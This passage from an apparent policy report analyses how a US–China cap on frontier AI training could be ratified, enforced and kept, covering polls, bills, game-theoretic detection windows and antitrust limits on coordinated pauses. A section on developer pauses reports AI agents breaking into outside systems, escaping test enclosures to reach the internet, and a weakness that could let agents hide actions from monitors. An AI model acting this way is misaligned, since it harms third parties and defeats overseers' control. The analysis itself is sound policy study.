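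A statute needs a majority in the House and, usually, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. It also needs the president's signature, unless two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. An override would take 11 more senators than the Democrats have, and up to 31 more representatives. By overriding a veto, Congress could impose a pause on American companies, but it could not make the president negotiate one with China.

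Congress can approve an international agreement by ordinary law, as it did with the 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers. A 1961 law requires either a treaty or legislation for any obligation that would limit American "armaments" in a militarily significant way. A president who wanted to avoid a vote could argue that a company's training run is not an armament, though senators who wanted a vote would dispute this.

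An executive agreement is much quicker because it needs only the president. But promising a foreign government to stop a company's lawful work does not give a president the power to do it. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman needed authority from Congress to seize steel mills and keep them running. A president who agreed to a cap would likewise need a law that allowed its enforcement, whether an existing one or a new one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would supply some of that power. As the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". That standard might cover a short pause after a bad accident, but probably not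 a standing cap agreed for diplomatic reasons.

In the United States, treaties often need a statute as well as Senate approval. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to private companies until October 1998. That law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate had already forbidden inspectors to send samples from American sites to foreign laboratories. Legislators who demand strict inspections of a rival may therefore weaken the inspections their own country accepts in return.

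| Route | Whose consent it needs | Votes needed from outside the Democratic party | Power over private developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of senators voting | 11 senators | Usually needs a separate statute |
| Statute | Both houses and the president | 4 senators, or 11 senators and up to 31 representatives after a veto | Yes |
| Executive agreement | The president | None | Only what existing law gives |
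| Informal understanding | The president | None | None |

The oral understanding about military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting belongs in the last row. Neither leader needed anyone's permission or gave up much. The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in 2005 that presidents use treaties partly to show foreign governments that they are serious, because a president who did not mean to comply would be less willing to go through the Senate. By her argument, China should be wary of an American president who offered a cap on training but wanted to keep it informal, though an informal offer might be the only kind the president could make.

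### Why dovish presidents pay more

In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue that a dovish president has to concede more at home to secure arms control than a hawkish one does. A dove would probably support most agreements, so undecided senators and voters learn little about a particular treaty from a dove's praise and more from a hawk's support. A dovish president therefore needs endorsements from hawks in the other party, and those hawks can ask for something in return.

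New START, which Barack Obama signed with Russia in April 2010, is a good example. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Democrats and their allies had 58 Senate seats at the time of the vote, so Obama needed nine Republicans to reach two-thirds if everyone voted. Jon Kyl, who led the bargaining for the Republicans, wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. The administration promised about $85 billion over ten years, and Obama assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defence. In December the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, but Kyl did not. If the vote had been delayed a few weeks, until the new Congress, Obama would have needed 14 Republicans.

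It is hard to say how much of the $85 billion was a concession to secure the treaty, because Obama had asked for a larger weapons budget in February 2010, two months before he signed, and his officials thought the ageing factories needed the money.

Hawkish leaders also have to make concessions to win support for an agreement. George Perkovich, in *No Losers*, a paper on the future of nuclear arms control, writes that U.S. presidents usually need the military's endorsement and usually get it by funding other weapons. In 1972, while Nixon was negotiating SALT, Senator Stuart Symington complained that the talks were an effort to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". Perkovich adds that administrations sometimes propose terms they know a rival will refuse, because appearing to seek arms control helps them get new weapons through Congress.

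In return for supporting a limit on AI training, hawkish senators might ask for a larger military AI programme or a permanent ban on selling advanced chips to China. Either concession could damage the agreement. Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect, and China has been asking for looser chip controls since the talks in Geneva.

If the argument about hawks holds for AI, Trump could get a limit through the Senate with fewer concessions than a Democrat could. Republicans would find it hard to call him weak on China, and many Democrats already want stricter rules. A Democrat who took office in 2029 with the same agreement might have to make concessions to win each Republican vote. But presidents with a hawkish reputation usually got it by opposing such agreements, and Trump has shown no sign of wanting one.

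### What Americans say about slowing AI

Polls in the autumn of 2026 found wide support for slowing AI down. Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, presents a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* gives more figures from that survey, and the Russian news agency Interfax gives its sample size. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered people four options for what American AI companies should do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov poll, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports an older poll that a Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran together. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked about leadership instead of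 speed.

| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | What American AI companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Whether to slow or stop development | Most would slow it but not stop it |
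| Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important it is for the US to lead in AI | 43% extremely or very, 22% not too or not at all |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

The Quinnipiac sample size comes from *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*, by the partisan Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News. The university pays for its own polls, according to its methods note (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). None of the other sponsors in the table is an AI campaign group, which matters because campaigners can choose question wording that helps them.

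Support for slowing AI development does not necessarily mean support for a cap on training. Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Someone who gave that answer might be content with better testing before release, and might never have considered limits on training compute.

Differences between the parties affect the prospects for winning the 11 missing Senate votes. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Interfax reports that 45% of adults in the same poll thought competing with other countries was highly important, including 63% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats. Pew's figures for American leadership are similar, at 54% for Republicans and 34% for Democrats. A Republican senator who voted for a limit would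 risk losing the support of voters who want to stay ahead of China.

CBS News found that most Americans would slow AI development and that most also said the United States must develop AI faster than China. These answers are compatible if both countries slow down and the United States stays ahead, but that is the agreement China has the least reason to sign.

Few pollsters have asked about a limit that China does not share. The Fox News question comes close, but it asks people to choose between careful development and rapid advance, without asking them to imagine China racing ahead during an American pause. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* describes an earlier poll, from September 2023, which YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. It put the argument "better us than China" to 1,118 Americans in five different questions, and a majority rejected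 it each time. China then had no model close to the American frontier, so the risk of it pulling ahead may have seemed remote. In Pew's 2026 survey, 36% thought China was already ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was.

Support also matters less to a politician if voters do not act on it. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Even among those who thought extinction was likely, only about one in thirteen named AI.

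By November this seemed to have changed. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Crowell & Moring report that 56% called them a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, which people dislike for their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. Voters could have given that answer without caring about the training of larger models, or even while favouring fast development.

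A poll about one particular bill has a different weakness. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) was published on 10 September, but Senator Bernie Sanders did not formally introduce the bill until 23 September, so respondents had at most a pollster's short description to go by. The result suggests that the general idea is popular, but it is much weaker evidence that voters would support the actual text after months of advertising against it.

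### Bills, money and the midterms

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced, is the closest thing before Congress to a training limit. The House version, as summarised by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about half of what GPT-4 took. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence could adjust that threshold each year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

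The exit condition for this pause depends on the department, so an administration that disliked the pause could end it by hiring quickly and writing weak rules. An administration that liked it, or a Congress that refused to fund the department, could make it last for years. The condition, as The Standard describes it, does not depend on China's conduct, so the pause would be unilateral.

A unilateral pause would weaken an American negotiator's position, since China would have little reason to make concessions in exchange for a limit the United States had already adopted. The threat of such a pause might still lead a reluctant president to negotiate. Senator Mansfield's proposals to withdraw troops from Europe helped push Nixon's administration into talks it might otherwise have avoided, and a president who expected Congress to impose a pause would similarly prefer one that China shared. For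 now, the threat is weak because Trump can veto a bill that imposes a pause.

Other bills are more likely to pass. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they pressed for a vote in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about their companies' products. The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors in both parties, would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports. As described, neither bill would cap training, but both would leave officials better informed about it.

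Trump opposed slowing down throughout. On 14 September he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and that Xi had just announced China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". Whether or not this account of Xi's position was accurate, Trump was using it to argue against American rules. Putnam calls it "reverberation" when one government's statements change opinion inside another country. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned against smothering innovation and signalled that the House would not act on AI before the elections.

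Money reinforced this opposition. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that AI billionaires, including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Chip sellers have a separate interest, because a cap on training would reduce demand for their product whichever developer was ahead. Lau and colleagues write that the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

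Democrats won both houses, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, by Crowell & Moring's count. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans in a Quinnipiac poll would oppose a data centre in their community. The ballot measures do not limit training, since a developer can build somewhere else. But if they slowed the growth of American computing power, China would benefit without having promised anything.

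Some of the new members want much more. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after calling for a pause on AI development, and the state's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, wants to ban superintelligence. The members whose votes are still needed sound more cautious. Lau and colleagues describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, that aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. That aim seems to leave very little room for a limit unless China shares it.

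Congress may also prevent a president from offering China advanced chips in a deal. Lawmakers of both parties have been trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. In Putnam's terms, the ban would shrink the American win-set by excluding any deal that exchanged those chips for a cap on training. Schelling's logic suggests that this could strengthen a negotiator, but only if China wanted a deal enough to accept one without the chips.

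### Whether the White House Accord forestalled binding rules

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It does not limit training. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Senate opponents blocked an AI bill the same day.

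The companies and the president may have wanted to head off stricter regulation, and there is good evidence that this can work. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. People in each group became less keen on strict regulation when they learned that companies had adopted a modest voluntary programme. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, and most of the leading American developers have joined the Accord. However, the experiments were about pollution, and people may be harder to reassure about an industry they distrust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

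The Accord cannot be the main reason Congress did nothing that autumn, because Johnson had signalled two weeks earlier that the House would not act. It also did not end work on legislation. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was making the FRONTIER Act stricter after the elections and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

The Accord might even make a law easier to pass. Both the Accord and the FRONTIER Act include independent audits, so companies that keep their promise will already have paid for much of what the bill requires. A similar shift began in 2023. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July, and Biden's executive order that October turned part of them into reporting duties. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows how easily such rules disappear when Congress has not passed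 them.

So far, the Accord seems to have given the administration an argument against legislation without changing what Congress did. A better test will come in 2027, when the signatories have to decide whether to support a bill that makes their promises compulsory. Even if it passed, the bill would only set binding rules on audits. Its main benefit for a cap on training would be a group of outside auditors already familiar with the companies' records.

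### Interests inside China

Outsiders have much less evidence about Chinese domestic politics. Chinese newspapers cannot freely report disputes between ministries, and officials rarely say publicly what they argued for. Outside analysts must rely mostly on formal rules, published plans and the government's behaviour in other fields.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies important treaties. It normally approves what the Communist Party's leaders put before it, so it has no visible equivalent of the US senator whose vote decides whether a treaty gets the required two-thirds majority. Leaders can still use the legislature as an excuse for delay. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and its officials have said since then that the legislature is reviewing it. Many outside experts think the leadership is waiting for the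 United States, which has not ratified the treaty either.

Putnam thought that diplomats from a dictatorship would have a harder time than those from a democracy claiming that domestic opposition limited what they could concede. Jessica Chen Weiss, in *Powerful Patriots* (2014), shows how Chinese leaders can partly get around this. They allowed large anti-American protests in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and prevented them in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Because protests are risky for the government, allowing them makes its claim to be under pressure more believable. No comparable public movement is pressing Beijing about frontier AI.

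Surveys suggest that the Chinese public is fairly happy with AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83% of people in China said products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese sample came from an online panel, which tends to be more urban and better off than the country as a whole, and respondents may be wary of criticising a government priority. The survey question also didn't cover training larger models. Still, Xi probably has much less to gain than an American president from using talks to quiet critics at home.

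China's government has tied its prestige to the spread of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, its cabinet, set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A cap on the largest training runs need not interfere with these targets, because companies could keep using the models they have. Provinces that have subsidised data centres would probably object more to a limit on chips than to a limit on training.

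Chinese companies would also disagree about which deal to make. Huawei sells AI chips to customers who cannot easily buy Nvidia's, so it gains from American export controls. By contrast, Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the United States had approved 150,000 American chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, though none had shipped. A deal that exchanged better access to chips for a cap on training might suit a company that mostly runs models for customers. It would hurt Huawei and be less welcome to a laboratory trying to reach the frontier. How much any of these companies can influence Xi on a question of national security is largely guesswork.

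Some people in China do want limits. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, one of the country's most honoured computer scientists, has signed international statements calling for "red lines" in AI development. The Party also has its own reason for caution, because it does not want any technology to escape its control. It already makes companies register many AI services before public release. This desire for control favours rules on what models may say and do, but it is much weaker evidence of support for a cap on training.

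If Xi agreed to a cap, he could impose it on companies faster than any American president could. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. But orders from Beijing are not always followed in the provinces. In 2021 the central government banned bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses full of specialised computers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that China's reported share of the world's mining fell to zero that July and was back above 20% by September. Its figures depend on where miners' internet connections appear to be, so some miners had probably been hiding their location all along.

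Those miners must have drawn more than a gigawatt of power, hundreds of times the power 3,200 H100s would need to break a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. Beijing might well search harder for a forbidden training run than it did for bitcoin miners, especially after a personal promise from Xi to an American president. But an American inspector who found such a run would have trouble telling whether Xi had ordered it or a provincial official had ignored it.

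## What keeps a promise to limit training from being broken

A government may sign a cap on AI training in good faith and break it a few years later. Sometimes a new leader disagrees with the old one. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left it under Trump, rejoined under Biden and gave notice of withdrawal again when Trump returned. A rival's progress can also lead a government to reconsider. If an equal cap let China catch up, an American president might regret a deal that had looked safe when the American lead was larger.

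Companies that have lost sales because of a cap will press to end it. A government may also doubt, or claim to doubt, that the other side is complying. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper on how such agreements should end, Finke (2026) notes that Russia suspended its participation in New START and accused the United States of breaking the treaty.

### How soon inspectors must find cheating

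A repeated game is a model in which the same players face the same choice many times and can react to what happened before. Suppose two governments have agreed to a cap on training, and each decides every quarter whether to comply. While both comply, each gets 6 points a quarter. A government that cheats gets 10 points a quarter until the other finds out. After that, both race openly and permanently, and each gets 2 points a quarter. The point values are illustrative.

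Let d be the weight a government puts on the next quarter compared with this one. If it always complies, it can expect 6/(1 − d) in total. If it cheats and the other side finds out after k quarters, it gets

10(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + 2dᵏ/(1 − d)

Complying is at least as good when

dᵏ ≥ (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5

With d at 0.9, dᵏ is 0.53 after six quarters and 0.48 after seven, so inspectors have to find the cheating within six quarters.

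The weight d, here 0.9 a quarter, covers both a government's impatience and the chance that the agreement will collapse for some other reason. A government that would put a weight of 0.97 on the next quarter, but sees a 7% chance each quarter that an election or a crisis will end the deal, should use about 0.9. A possible change of government therefore lowers d and weakens the promise while the current government is still in office.

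The table shows how other pressures change the time inspectors have. The value of d is 0.9 except in the second row.

| What changes | dᵏ must be at least | Latest discovery that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 6 quarters |
| The agreement looks shaky, so d is 0.8 | 0.50 | 3 quarters |
| Companies lose business, so complying pays 4 | 0.75 | 2 quarters |
| A breakthrough makes cheating pay 14 | 0.67 | 3 quarters |
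| A government expects to do better in an open race, which pays it 4 | 0.67 | 3 quarters |
| Sanctions cost an exposed cheat 2 a quarter | 0.40 | 8 quarters |

Monitoring that was fast enough when the governments signed may be too slow a few years later, even if it works exactly as before.

False alarms also make complying less valuable. If each quarter there is a 5% chance that an honest mistake looks like cheating and ends the agreement for good, the total value of complying falls from 60 points to about 48. Governments could limit the damage by suspending the agreement for a while instead of ending it, but a short suspension deters cheating only if inspectors find it quickly. If they find it after one quarter, the cheat has gained 4 points and would lose almost 7 from two quarters of open racing. If they take six quarters, the cheat has gained nearly 19 and would lose only about 7 from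 even a year of racing.

### When punishment comes too late

The model assumes that when one government cheats, the other can still punish it after finding out. That would no longer be true if the cheater gained a decisive lead before it was caught, because the other side could go back to racing but would already have lost.

Suppose a cheat either breaks out and keeps its 10 points a quarter forever, or is caught before it gains anything. With d at 0.9, a successful breakout is worth 100 points, an open race 20 and compliance 60. Cheating is worth more than complying if the chance of success is above 50%. If breakout is worth 30 points a quarter instead of 10, a chance of just over 14% is enough. A government that fears its rival is making this calculation may want to break out first.

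One large data centre could pass a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a day, so a margin of six quarters is comfortable only if a cheater gains slowly.

Whether a breakout could be decisive is disputed. Leads in AI have been short so far, and Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a secret training run gave one side a lead of that size and the other side could then catch up, the repeated game would describe the situation fairly well. It would no longer do so if AI systems could improve their successors so quickly that a lead of a few months kept growing. Governments that believe AI is close to that point have good reason to rely less on punishment and more on keeping breakout slow, for example by limiting how many chips anyone can gather in one place.

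### What developers promised and what they paused

There is no treaty to study, so the nearest evidence is what developers have promised. Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew this pledge in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

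The new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contains a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a public list of goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic says that missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on it but that they are "no hard commitments". Anthropic also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months.

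Anthropic changed its promise openly instead of breaking it in secret. But the pledge lasted less than three years, and the company dropped it before anyone had seen it carried out. No rival had promised anything in return, so this is strong evidence that competition weakens one-sided pledges. It is weaker evidence about a pact in which each side's restraint depends on the other's.

Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some training. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems.

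| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What it did before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Isolated its research systems better and extended monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Set new safety and security requirements for the run |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks | Added software to detect and block attempts to escape |
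| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Had AI agents attack its defences and fixed what they found |

Reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. A cap on pre-training alone would not have required any of these pauses.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the August measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the restart of the large run, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk tasks would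 wait until staff reviewed them by hand.

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its test agents then escaped their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and that it repaired the weaknesses they had used. OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the new defences, on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted.

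Outsiders had little means of checking this. In their August posts, neither company named an outside party that had confirmed the training had stopped, and each set its own conditions for resuming. Two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, ran a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

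Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the first pause a positive sign and argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, adds that the public has no assurance that the companies will take enough time under market pressure. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, describes both companies' measures as substantial but far narrower and shorter than what campaigners mean by a pause.

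The pauses show that a developer can stop important training at short notice and restart it within weeks. They are much weaker evidence about whether an agreement between states would hold. Each company was repairing its own systems, so it had a reason to stop regardless of what its competitors did, and it could restart when the repairs were finished. A government that keeps to a cap gives up training it would otherwise want because it expects the other side to do the same. It has a lasting temptation to cheat, so its rival needs proof that it is complying.

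Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It says that pacing within a company means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, while pacing across the industry needs coordination with governments in a form that outsiders can verify.

### Pausing together, and the law against it

Developers might stick to a promised pause for longer if their rivals paused too. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a scheme for this. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models. Other developers, once told, stop work on similar models too. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes once the models pass a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

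Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause, which differ mainly in who makes the developers comply. The weakest relies only on public pressure. In the second, the developers sign a contract with penalties, although a developer could pay the penalty and carry on. In the third, a single auditor tests everyone's models and decides when work may resume. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and a regulator enforces the pause. They think the shared auditor is the most promising, because it is more reliable than public pressure and easier to achieve than a law. They admit that developers might not trust one auditor with so much power. If there were several auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

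In August, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. Under this scheme, that finding could have stopped work on similar models at Anthropic and Google as well. In practice, each company responded to its own incidents.

The main legal obstacle is antitrust law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to slow development could look like a restriction on output. Companies would face much less legal risk if they agreed to share safety research but each still chose its own timetable.

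A safety motive may not protect a pacing agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. Their professional society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. Companies in a pacing agreement would need a better argument, for example that no company could offer a safe product without the agreement.

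Antitrust law became a practical obstacle in September 2026. Dario Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations between companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, answered that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver merely to talk about safety. A few days later, a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already made an illegal agreement to slow down, harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit does not show that such an agreement existed, but the risk of more lawsuits gives companies a reason to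 avoid even lawful talks.

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to let them slow down together. Current and former antitrust officials have doubted that the companies need one. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, invited developers to bring him their concerns.

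The officials and the companies are partly talking about different things. Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a pause would require. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether the agencies needed to give clearer guidance.

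Antitrust law also affects whether a pause would last. American courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so if a pausing contract violated antitrust law, its penalties might be unenforceable. Alaga and Schuett suggest that separate contracts with one auditor might reduce this risk, but they say they are not antitrust experts. Courts can treat separate contracts as one conspiracy if an intermediary organised them, as they did with Apple and e-book publishers.

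A company can admit outside evaluators without making any agreement with its competitors, which is one reason this was the easiest of Amodei's three steps. A statutory limit would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law has not made a deal with its rivals. Companies may lawfully lobby for such a law together.

### Ways to make a promise last

Domestic law makes a government's promise harder to reverse, because repealing a statute takes months of public debate, which also gives the other side warning. The protection is only partial, because a government can decline to enforce its own law. Congress voted in 2024 to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and in 2025 President Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban.

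Many treaties let a party leave after giving notice. New START required three months' notice and the Washington Naval Treaty two years'. Finke recommends four months for AI, which is shorter than the notice required by almost three-quarters of the 86 agreements in one study. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once could leave in time to stay ahead.

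That reasoning is about protecting the member that wants to leave, but the members that stay need protection too. They would prefer a longer notice period because the departing country may already have all the chips it needs. An agreement could partly satisfy both sides by keeping the cap and the inspectors in place until the notice period ends. The remaining members would then have four months to prepare, though they could not build much in that time.

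Finke's clause would require a country that leaves to cite extraordinary events, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did. That country would judge for itself whether its reasons are good enough, so the requirement would mostly affect its reputation. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some governments still do not accept that it has legally left.

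A country could still leave an agreement that has no withdrawal clause. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally rules out leaving such a treaty, but makes an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks a sudden AI breakthrough by someone outside the agreement might qualify. A government that has decided to leave will probably do so with or without a clause, and a clause at least gives the others some warning.

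Sanctions work best against countries that have few chips and need foreign suppliers. Scher and colleagues list economic sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and would let the coalition disrupt a forbidden project if those measures failed. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter even countries that had never signed. This is plausible for a small country but much less so for the United States or China, which could retaliate.

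Trade benefits that depend on compliance can deter cheating just as sanctions do. Suppose, in the repeated game, that each government receives an extra 2 points a quarter until the other finds it cheating. Complying then earns 8 points a quarter and undetected cheating earns 12, so dᵏ must be at least (12 − 8)/(12 − 2), or 0.4. This gives inspectors eight quarters to detect cheating, the same as a sanction of 2 points does. The benefit also gives countries a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, used both methods. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and its members later set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

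A benefit offered in return for limiting AI training has to be something the other side can take back. Exported chips stay useful after their new owner breaks the agreement, but the operator of a foreign data centre can cut off a customer the same day, so rented computing power would be a better reward. But a country that relied on rented computing power would have to trust the supplier not to withdraw it over an unrelated dispute.

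### Who decides when the limit ends

An exit condition is an event, date or finding that ends or relaxes a limit. A government that sees no lawful end to the limit has more reason to break its promise. Finke found that none of the treaties he surveyed defines what would count as achieving its purpose. They deal mainly with a country that wants to leave early.

He rates several possible conditions on how well they track whether AI has become safe enough to develop (accuracy), how easily everyone can agree that they have been met (verifiability), and how much freedom they leave each country (sovereignty).

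| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are generous. As Finke himself says, a period without incidents under a cap is weak evidence about models that nobody has been allowed to train. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose.

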